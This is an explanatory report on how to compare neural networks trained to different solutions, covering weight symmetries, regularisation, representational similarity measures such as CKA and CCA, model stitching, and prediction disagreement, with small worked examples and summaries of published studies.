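# Comparing trained solutions of the same neural network: how regularisation changes the representations and functions learned

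## Why one network can be trained to many different solutions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Training the same network twice on the same examples usually produces different numbers. The two trained networks may perform equally well but differ in their internal activity or in their answers to new inputs. Researchers compare such networks to measure the differences and find out which parts of the training procedure cause them.

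A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the values from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and an input's representation in a hidden layer is the pattern of activity it produces there.

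The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces this loss, often millions of times. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, both fixed by a single number called the seed. Because a network could memorise its training examples, researchers also report its held-out accuracy, which is the share of examples kept out of training that it gets right.

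In this report, a solution is a setting of the weights, reached by training, that meets a stated level of training error. Its function is the whole rule it computes from inputs to outputs, including for inputs nobody has tried.

Copies of a network trained from different random starts can be about equally accurate yet learn partly different features. In an early experiment, reported in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image-recognition network from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their held-out accuracy ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then took two of the networks and matched each unit in the first with the unit in the second whose activity correlated with it best. In the earliest layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had correlations near 0.3, so the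 second network had no real counterpart for those units.

### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Part of the variety comes from the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input, because every later layer still receives the same sums. A layer of 10 units has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 such orderings. Training doesn't favour any of them, and two runs from different random starts have almost no chance of reaching the same one.

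ReLU units also allow rescaling, a second kind of change that leaves the network's output the same. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias doubles its activity, and halving its outgoing weights then gives the next layer the same input as before. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) whenever c is positive. A smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent doesn't have this property, so networks that use it allow reordering but not this kind of rescaling. Rescaling gives a continuous line of copies of each solution for every hidden unit, in addition to the large but finite number that reordering gives.

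Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that any sufficiently regular rule for changing the weights that can be applied to every possible setting of them, and never changes the function, is a combination of reordering hidden units and rescaling them by positive factors. They use this result to count a network's degrees of freedom. A network with 2 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU units and 1 output has 41 weights and biases, but rescaling removes one degree of freedom for each hidden unit, which leaves 31.

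That theorem covers rules that work everywhere in the space of weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) points out that particular settings of the weights can have extra freedom, but also shows that a sizeable region of the space has none. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value, because nothing downstream uses its activity. If one unit exactly duplicates another, the two can share the outgoing weight in any proportion. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) used both methods to change a network's hidden activity without changing its function. Both methods need spare units, so large networks offer more opportunities to use them than small ones.

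### What the training data leave open

The changes so far keep the output the same on every input. Training is much less restrictive, since the loss depends only on the training examples. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with the value zero, in every training image. The weights leading out of that pixel are always multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the loss. They can still affect the output for an image with a white corner. Braun and colleagues made changes of this sort to small networks trained on handwritten digits. The altered networks kept their test error on clean images, but lost more accuracy than the originals when the researchers added noise to the inputs, because the noise varied the inputs in directions that the training images had never used.

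A much smaller network shows the same freedom with no idle inputs at all. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units each on the exclusive-or task. The task has four examples, the points (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The right label is 1 if the two coordinates have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. Only 296 of the runs brought the loss below the target of 10⁻¹². Those 296 fell into six clusters, and the clusters into two families. In simplified form, a typical member of each family computes the following score, where a positive score means label 1:

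- first family: |x₂ − x₁|/√2 − 1/√2
- second family: 1/√2 − |x₁ + x₂|/√2

Both formulas give −0.71 on the two same-sign points and +0.71 on the two opposite-sign points, so on the training data they agree exactly. Now put in the point (0, 0), midway between the four examples. The first formula gives −0.71, hence label 0, and the second gives +0.71, hence label 1. The cluster sizes add up to 140 networks in the first family and 156 in the second, which is close to a coin toss. The training data cannot settle which answer is right at the centre, and the random start settled it instead. (Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their six types are the only ones; another optimiser or another range of starting weights might turn up more.)

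Networks can also reach different solutions when they train on far more than four examples. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of identical models on the same sequence of about 65 million artificial examples, then compared the probabilities that each pair predicted for fresh examples. The loss on fresh examples was about the same however they initialised the models or shuffled the data, but individual predictions differed, even in models with a single hidden unit. Different starting weights and shuffling each increased the disagreement. Fixing the seed does not always determine a run completely. Some disagreement remained when both models started with the same weights and shuffling was kept to a minimum, because the software processed the examples within a batch in no fixed order and rounding errors built up.

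Snapp and Shamir also distinguish this disagreement from overfitting, in which a network fits noise in its training data and so does worse on new data. The disagreement they describe doesn't reduce average performance. They also found that ending training too early causes a similar disagreement that is easy to confuse with the first. A plain linear model has a single best setting of its weights, but pairs of linear models trained on heavily shuffled data still disagreed because training ended before either reached that setting. More data reduces this kind of disagreement, but not the kind between networks that have settled at different minima.

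So two solutions can differ at three depths:

- **Weights only.** The units come in a different order. The activity is the same apart from the labelling of the units, and the usual measures of similarity between layers ignore the labelling.
- **Representation, with the same function.** Hidden activity differs, for instance because some units have larger incoming weights or duplicates, but the output is identical on every input.
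- **Function.** The outputs agree on the training data, or nearly so, and differ somewhere else.

Only a difference in function affects what the network does for a user. A difference in representation matters to anyone trying to infer how the network works from its activity, and it can also change the network's behaviour later if further training or noise alters the weights.

### Regularisers, and an example with two weights

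A regulariser is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Explicit regularisers are deliberate additions, such as a penalty on large weights or random noise during training. Implicit regularisers are side effects of choices that every training run requires, such as the size of the starting weights, the step size and the number of examples in a batch.

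The smallest network in which all of this happens has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function. The first weight, a, multiplies the input and the second, b, multiplies the result, so the network computes a × b × x. The target output is 4x. If the inputs are scaled so that their average square is 1, the training loss is (ab − 4)², which is zero for every pair of weights whose product is 4.

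| Weights (a, b) | Hidden activity for input 3 | Output for input 3 | Squared norm, a² + b² | Change in ab if b rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 3 | 12 | 17 | 0.1 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 12 | 8 | 0.2 |
| (8, 0.5) | 24 | 12 | 64.25 | 0.8 |

The function is 4x in every row, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the three solutions, even though their hidden activity differs by a factor of up to eight. An L2 penalty does distinguish them, because it adds a small multiple of the squared norm to the loss. Since a² + b² equals (a − b)² + 2ab, and 2ab is 8 for every perfect fit, the squared norm is smallest when a and b are equal, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The same arithmetic applies to each unit of a larger ReLU network. Deng and colleagues note that weight decay, the usual name for this penalty, evens out the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights in such networks.

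Without a penalty, the starting weights determine which solution the network reaches. Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, analysed chains of this kind with a target product of 1 instead of 4. When the steps are extremely small, a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b changes at a rate proportional to a, with the same constant of proportionality, so a² − b² stays fixed during training. With a target of 4, a network that starts at (0.2, 0.1) ends within a hundredth of (2, 2), while one that starts at (3.9, 0.5) ends very near (4, 1). *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves the corresponding law for every unit of a deep fully connected network: the squared size of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights stays fixed.

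Real training takes steps of a noticeable size, so the law holds only approximately. In the two-weight network, a step of size s multiplies the gap a² − b² by 1 − 4s²(ab − 4)². For modest steps, this factor is slightly below 1 while the fit is imperfect, so the weights drift towards balance. The drift stops once the loss reaches zero. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the loss, which keeps pushing the product off its target, so the gap keeps shrinking. Ginsburg proved this for step sizes that adapt to the weights, and found that noise added to the training inputs acts in much the same way. Large steps also have a more direct effect, because gradient descent cannot settle where the loss rises too steeply for the step size. The largest step that allows it to settle is about 0.016 around (8, 0.5) and 0.125 around (2, 2). The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022)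 reports that small starting weights and large steps both lead to balanced layers in a broader class of networks.

In this example the regulariser can change only the weights and the representation, because only one function fits the data perfectly. Larger networks can usually represent more than one such function. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies models in which many solutions reach zero training loss, and finds that the ratio between the starting weights of different layers strongly affects which model training produces.

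### When a comparison is fair

The penalty makes a and b equal, but it also reduces their product, an effect the table does not show. For a penalty of m times the squared norm, with m below 4, the sum of the training loss and the penalty is lowest where a and b are equal and their product is 4 − m. With m = 0.1, the network ends at about (1.97, 1.97) and computes 3.9x, with a training loss of 0.01.

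Suppose a researcher compares this network with the unpenalised one that ended near (4, 1). They differ in balance, which is the effect of interest, but also in how well they fit the data, and any measurement of their functions or activity mixes these two differences. The researcher can avoid this by matching the networks on training error. If the unpenalised run is stopped when its loss falls to 0.01, its weights are about (3.99, 0.98). Both networks then compute 3.9x, and any remaining difference is due to which of the equally good fits each network reached. A regulariser strong enough to change the training error confounds the comparison unless the researcher stops the unpenalised run early in this way or weakens the penalty until the errors agree.

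When networks are matched on error before being compared, the choice of error measure matters. Multiplying the output of either exclusive-or formula by 10 leaves all four labels correct but lowers the training loss from 0.40 to less than 0.001. Two networks can therefore both reach 100% training accuracy at very different stages of training, so matching on training loss is stricter. Held-out accuracy is less suitable for matching because it is often one of the outcomes a study sets out to compare. Li and colleagues reported close agreement in held-out accuracy, which shows that their four networks performed comparably but not that their training losses were equal. Theiss and colleagues did impose a common ceiling on the loss, but this excluded 704 of their 1,000 runs, so their two families describe only the runs that met the ceiling.

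## Comparing solutions by their internal activity

Two networks trained to the same error may represent their inputs differently. Reordering and rescaling make it unhelpful to compare their weights directly, so researchers usually feed both networks the same inputs, record the activity of one layer in each, and compute how similar the recordings are. The similarity score depends on the chosen inputs and on which differences the measure ignores. It also means little without knowing what two unrelated networks would score.

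### Recording the activity

To compare the internal activity of two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, called probe inputs. Recording a layer of p units on n probe inputs gives a table with n rows and p columns. Each row is the representation of one input, and each column is the activity of one unit across all the inputs. Below, X is the table for one network and Y the table for the other. The two layers can have different widths, but each row must correspond to the same input in both tables. Most measures also require centring the tables, which means subtracting each column's average from that column.

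The score holds only for the probe inputs. Two layers could respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differently to sketches, and a comparison using only photographs would not show the difference.

Four probe inputs are enough to show how the measures work. Let u = (1, 1, −1, −1) and v = (1, −1, 1, −1) each list one value per input. Three small networks, with no activation function, have the following activity and outputs:

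| Network | Hidden activity | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | 1 | u |
| B | u and 3v | 1 and 0 | u |
| C | u and 3v | 0 and 1/3 | v |

A and B give the same output on all four inputs, but B has a second, stronger signal in its hidden layer that has no effect on the output. B and C have identical hidden activity, yet their outputs have opposite signs on the second and third inputs.

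### Which differences to disregard

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to a layer's activity never alters the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six kinds of change that researchers commonly treat as harmless:

- reordering the units
- rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points that the inputs form
- multiplying all the activity by one positive number
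- adding a constant to each unit
- any invertible linear transformation, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units without losing information
- an invertible linear transformation together with added constants

Reordering is a special case of rotation and reflection, which are in turn special cases of invertible linear transformations. A measure that is invariant to more of these transformations can detect fewer differences.

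Researchers have disagreed most about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear transformations. Raghu and colleagues (2017) argued that it should, because the next layer's weights can undo any such transformation and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raised two objections. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, nearly any two tables are linear transformations of each other, so a measure that ignores these transformations cannot tell the tables apart. Second, these transformations affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activity varies most, and networks trained from different random starts resemble each other most in those directions, so the amount of variation along each direction is informative.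 Kornblith and colleagues therefore preferred a measure that ignores only rotation, reflection and overall scaling.

Neither position matches the reordering and rescaling of units that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. In general, no choice of incoming weights makes a ReLU layer produce a rotated version of its activity, and rescaling a single unit changes any score that depends on the size of the activity along each direction.

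### Six measures on the four inputs

In the formulas below, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table M, and all tables are centred.

One-to-one unit matching pairs every unit in one layer with a different unit in the other, choosing the pairing π that makes the average correlation as high as possible:

matching score = max over π of (1/p) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i))

Correlation doesn't change when a unit's activity is multiplied by a positive factor or shifted by a constant, so this measure is unaffected by either of the changes that preserve a ReLU network's function. Li and colleagues compared it with the looser method that lets several units share a partner. The two methods agreed for most units, but when they differed, the strict pairs were often much worse. One possible reason is that networks devote different numbers of units to the same feature. If six units in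 one network respond to faces and five do in the other, strict matching leaves one face unit with an almost unrelated partner. In the example, A's single unit matches B's first unit perfectly, and B's second unit has no partner.

Linear regression allows mixtures of units. It fits each unit of X as a weighted sum of the units of Y and reports the share of the variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − min over W of ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖²

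R² depends on which layer predicts the other. B predicts A perfectly, because A's only signal is one of B's units. A predicts u perfectly but none of 3v. The squared entries of u add up to 4 and those of 3v to 36, so A explains 4/40, or 10%, of B's variance. R² is invariant to any invertible linear transformation of the predicting layer, but only to rotation, reflection and overall scaling of the predicted layer.

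Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the layers symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then looks for another pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. With correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, where p is the width of the narrower layer, the simplest summary is

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

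Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to invertible linear transformations of both layers. For example, if the activity of layer A has only one direction and layer B reproduces it exactly, the score is 1. Two common variants depend partly on variance. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variance before computing the correlations, and PWCCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the original activity.

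The other three measures compare how the inputs relate to one another within each layer, so they never need to pair up the units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer and correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr over pairs i < j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

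The user chooses the distance and the type of correlation, and these choices can affect the result. In A, the first and second inputs coincide, and both are 2 away from the third. In B, the first input is 6 away from the second but only 2 away from the third. With Euclidean distances, RSA is 0 if it correlates the ranks of the distances and −0.44 if it correlates the distances themselves. Both versions are invariant to rotation, reflection, overall scaling and added constants.

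Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products in place of distances. The table XXᵀ is a representational similarity matrix, whose entry for inputs i and j is the sum of the products of their activities. Its first row is (1, 1, −1, −1) for A and (10, −8, 8, −10) for B. CKA treats each similarity matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The linear version simplifies to

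CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For A and B this is 16 / (4 × 36.2), or 0.11. The measure is invariant to rotation, reflection and overall scaling, and centring removes any added constants. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs, which usually gave much the same results.

Procrustes distance, also called shape distance, rotates one cloud of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, then adds up the squared gaps that remain:

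d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊

Here ‖M‖₊ is the sum of the singular values of M, which are the factors by which M stretches space along its main directions. Researchers usually scale both tables to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 first, so that overall scale doesn't affect the distance and d² stays between 0 and 2. A and B are 1.37 apart.

| Measure | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 1 for A's unit, no partner for B's second | 1 |
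| Linear regression | 100% of A from B, 10% of B from A | 100% both ways |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (ranks of distances) | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 1 |
| Procrustes d² (0 means identical) | 1.37 | 0 |
| Same output? | On all four inputs | On two of four |

CCA and CKA give different scores for A and B because they handle B's extra signal, v, differently. CCA weights each shared direction equally and leaves out directions that only one layer has. CKA weights directions by their variance, and v accounts for 90% of the variance in B. Shrinking B's second unit from 3v to v raises CKA from 0.11 to 0.71, while the output stays the same and mean CCA stays at 1. A low CKA score can therefore come from a large signal that has no effect on the output.

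All six measures score B and C as identical, which is correct for the hidden layer. The two networks compute different functions only because their output weights differ. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final layer accounts for the difference, as it does here. Networks with different representations can still give the same outputs, as A and B do. Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this separation between representation and function for two-layer linear networks.

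These measures are also unsuitable for comparing outputs. A network that outputs u and one that outputs −u have a CKA of 1, although they disagree on every input.

### What unrelated networks would score

Two layers of pure noise can have a CKA of 0.3, so a score that high doesn't necessarily mean that two layers are similar. If both layers have 500 units with independent random activity, the expected CKA is roughly 500/(n + 500), where n is the number of probe inputs. This is 0.33 for 1,000 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance level rises with the ratio of width to number of inputs, so wider networks can appear more alike just because they are wider. Measures that compare nearest neighbours have a much lower chance level. If the score is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the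 two layers have in common, unrelated layers average k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

Depth can also inflate scores. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs and two 24-layer networks have 576, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

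Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in random order so that each row of X is paired with the activity for an unrelated input, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times to find the scores the measure gives when there is no relationship. They then set a threshold near the top of those scores, set any score below it to zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, they also take the highest score over all pairs in each shuffle.

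They applied this to the claim that networks converge on similar representations as they grow, even when some train on images and others on text. Most of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar measures disappeared. The networks still had similar sets of near neighbours for each input, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched.

Shuffling also shows that four inputs are too few to prove much. Four rows can be ordered in 24 ways, and 16 of those orders give A and B a CKA at least as high as their real score of 0.11. The average over all 24 is 0.37. Even the perfect score for B and C occurs in 4 of the 24 orders.

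A comparison of regularisers needs another baseline, the similarity score between two runs that differ only in their seed. If a network trained with dropout and one trained without it score 0.8, and two networks trained without it from different seeds also score 0.8, the comparison gives no evidence that dropout changed the representation. Averaged over many pairs of runs, the baseline score also measures how consistent a training method's representations are.

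### Model stitching

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's activity. A researcher takes the layers of one network up to some point and feeds their activity through a small linear layer, the stitch, into the remaining layers of a second network. The researcher freezes both networks, trains only the stitch, and measures the accuracy of the combination. If the combination is at least as accurate as the complete second network, researchers usually conclude that the two networks are compatible at that layer.

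A and B are compatible in both directions, because a stitch can pass u from either network to the other's output weights. Unlike CKA, stitching therefore ignores B's unused signal. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches with a bound on a stitched network's error that depends on the alignment between the two layers' similarity matrices.

The trained stitch can also create agreement that wasn't there before. If C is the sender, A is the receiver, and the stitch is trained to produce v, it learns to extract v from C's activity and pass it to A's output weight. The combined network is then right on every input, although A itself only ever produced u.

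Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found the same problem in full-sized networks. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits, with one colour per digit class, so either colour or shape was enough to determine the label. They trained one network to rely on shape and others to rely on colour, including one trained only on plain coloured squares. All the colour networks were compatible with the shape network at every layer.

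A colour network trained on digits might have kept some shape information, so the researchers instead used one trained on plain squares. They stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain squares. The combination reached 100% accuracy, against 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. They then replaced the squares network with random noise in ten clusters, one for each label, and the noise was also compatible with the digit network.

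The results on photographs were more mixed. Feeding clustered noise into a network trained on ImageNet gave 4% to 5% accuracy at the two earliest layers tested and 97% to 100% at later ones, against a baseline of 76%. Measured by top-choice accuracy, a network trained on photographs was compatible with one trained to recognise birdsong only just before the final classifier, where accuracy was 88% against 78%. A network trained on images with altered textures never became compatible with the standard ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, which succeeded too, especially at later layers.

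Their explanation is that the receiver needs little more than well-separated clusters, which a linear stitch can move to positions that the receiver maps to the correct outputs. When they added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell. Many of these tests go beyond the usual procedure, because they train the stitch on a task the receiver wasn't trained on. The first colour experiment follows the usual procedure, however, and it also shows that successful stitching doesn't establish that two networks use the same features of the input. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, since training may have failed to find a mapping that exists.

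One possible remedy is to change the stitch's training target. The stitch can be trained so that the combined network gives the correct labels or the receiver's usual outputs, or it can be fitted by least squares to match the receiver's activity at the join. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses the least-squares fit both as a matching method and as a similarity score. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training on outputs is too lenient, and that matching activity at the join is too strict because it gives weight to directions that later layers never use. It instead trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activity at every layer from the join to the last hidden layer. In the four-input example, matching A to B at the join would penalise the missing 3v, but matching the later layers would not.

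### Tests against known differences

To choose between measures, researchers need pairs of networks whose similarity they already know. Kornblith and colleagues assumed that, in two copies of a network trained from different random starts, layers at the same depth should be the most alike. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network and used each measure to find the matching layers. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well. The test also relies on the assumption that different random starts lead to similar representations, which is often what researchers comparing solutions want to measure.

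In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay stable under changes that don't. They tested a version of the language model BERT with 12 hidden layers. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

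CKA had the opposite weakness of missing large changes. The researchers removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those that varied least, until the score changed more than it would with a new random seed. For CKA, they had to remove 97% of the directions. By then, a simple classifier reading the layer's activity had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold when 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA when 55% were gone and accuracy was 75%.

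Suppose two layers vary along the same two directions, with sizes 10 and 1 in one network and 10 and 3 in the other. Their CKA is 0.997, because CKA depends on the fourth powers of the sizes, so the largest direction dominates. CCA shows no difference. Procrustes distance, before any scaling, is the sum of the squared differences in size, which is 4.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether differences in networks' activity on ordinary inputs could predict differences in accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. They took 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed of their final training stage. On a set of sentences designed to expose models that rely on overlapping words, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They then measured how far each model's activity on ordinary sentences was from that of the most accurate model. This distance correlated with the model's shortfall in accuracy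 at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. When the seed of the earlier training stage varied too, no correlation on two other sets of difficult sentences exceeded 0.25. For image networks tested on corrupted pictures, the correlations were 0.06 or lower. Similar activity on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that two networks will behave similarly on unfamiliar ones.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) followed with a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, which covers 24 similarity measures, 14 kinds of network and six tests. Two tests compare networks that differ only in random seed and check whether pairs with less similar activity also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different amounts of random labelling, different artificial clues to the label (shortcuts), or different alterations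 to the inputs (augmentation). The last checks whether layers further apart within a network get lower similarity scores.

The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet-18, an image network, on 100 classes of ImageNet. The Jaccard measure is the overlap between an input's nearest neighbours in the two layers. A score of 1 is perfect in every row.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
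|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
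| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure did best throughout. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Preparing the data differently also changed the results. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 on the random-label test for BERT when the researchers scaled the tables to equal size, and 0.86 when they did not.

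The test on individual predictions most directly addresses whether networks with similar internal activity compute similar functions. The best of the 24 measures reached a correlation of 0.56 for BERT and 0.45 for ResNet-18, so internal activity explains some of the variation between seeds but leaves much of it unexplained. Klabunde and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer, and they acknowledge that networks built to differ may not differ internally in the way the test assumes.

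Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoided that uncertainty by writing the solutions by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They hard-coded Transformers with six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They then repeatedly checked whether a network's activity was closer to that of another variant of the same algorithm or to that of a variant of a different one. The score is 0 if the variant of the same algorithm is always closer, and 1 if each is closer equally often. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

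Linear similarity can therefore distinguish networks that solve a task in different ways but give nearly identical answers, at least when a researcher compares whole families of networks. The method is harder to apply to an ordinary trained network, because the researcher must first work out which parts of it the task depends on, then alter the other parts to create variants that still use the same algorithm.

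## Comparing solutions by the shape of the function

Networks with similar internal activity can still give different outputs, so researchers also compare the functions that networks compute. The simplest measures need only the networks' outputs. Others compare how steep the functions are or how they divide up the space of possible inputs. No measure can cover every possible input, so two networks that match on the inputs checked may still differ on others.

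### Prediction disagreement

Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers:

disagreement = (number of test inputs with different predicted labels) / (number of test inputs)

Papers about replacing one version of a model with the next usually call it churn.

Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of inputs. They disagree on none if they make exactly the same mistakes. They agree wherever both are right, so they can disagree only on inputs that at least one gets wrong, which is at most 5% + 5%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states the general rule that disagreement never exceeds the sum of the two error rates. Classifiers with different accuracies must disagree on some inputs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of classifiers with 90%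 and 91% accuracy, which disagree on at least 1% of inputs and at most 19%.

Less accurate networks can therefore disagree on more inputs. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues includes versions of the measure that correct for this. One of them subtracts the smallest disagreement possible given the two accuracies, then divides by the difference between the largest and smallest possible disagreement. A disagreement of 4% becomes 0.4 for two networks with 95% accuracy, but 0.1 for two with 80% accuracy. This correction requires the correct labels as well as the networks' outputs, which are all the raw measure needs.

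The choice of test inputs can change the measured disagreement considerably. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) repeated its measurements on three splits of each dataset into training and test examples. For ordinary training on BACE, a dataset of molecules, the disagreement rate varied by 5.6 percentage points between splits. Comparing two training methods on the same split removes some of this variation, but the difference between methods still varied by up to 3.9 points between splits.

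Disagreement also doesn't account for how confident each network is. A classifier computes a score for each label, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In a task with two labels, two networks count as disagreeing if they give the first label probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, but as agreeing if they give it 0.51 and 0.99.

In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks to distinguish two classes of photograph. They measured each network's confidence by the gap between its two logits on 4,000 test images. They compared each network's distribution of gaps with that of the other 99 networks averaged together, and estimated what share of the data they had to discard before a statistical test could no longer distinguish the two. Two networks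 could have similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average, yet one had low confidence on many more images.

This method compares distributions, so it ignores which image has which gap. A network with gaps of 3 and −3 on two images has the same distribution as one with gaps of −3 and 3, although the two networks disagree on both images. The method can therefore supplement prediction disagreement but can't replace it.

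### Decision-boundary variability

A single pair of runs may happen to be unusually alike. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the disagreement over repeated runs of the same training procedure. Its measure, decision-boundary variability, is the probability that two randomly chosen runs give different labels to a randomly chosen input. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. When the boundary moves between runs, the inputs it passes over change label, but the measure doesn't capture how far it moves.

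Lei and colleagues trained each type of network ten times with different seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The measure needs no labels, so they could test the networks on 100,000 artificial images from a generator trained on the same collections. The results therefore apply to inputs that resemble the training data, to the extent that the generator imitates that data.

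Variability and test error rose and fell together during training. When 20% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, both fell, rose and fell again. A regulariser that only slows training could therefore appear to change the variability, which is another reason to match networks on training error before comparing them.

Lei and colleagues also proved that high variability implies high error. In the two-label case, if a share p of runs gets an input wrong, two random runs disagree on that input with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all inputs, this is at most 2e(1 − e), where e is the average error and is at most one half. With an average error of 5%, variability can't exceed 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% that a single pair of runs can reach. High error doesn't imply high variability, because if every run makes the same mistakes, variability is zero however large the error is.

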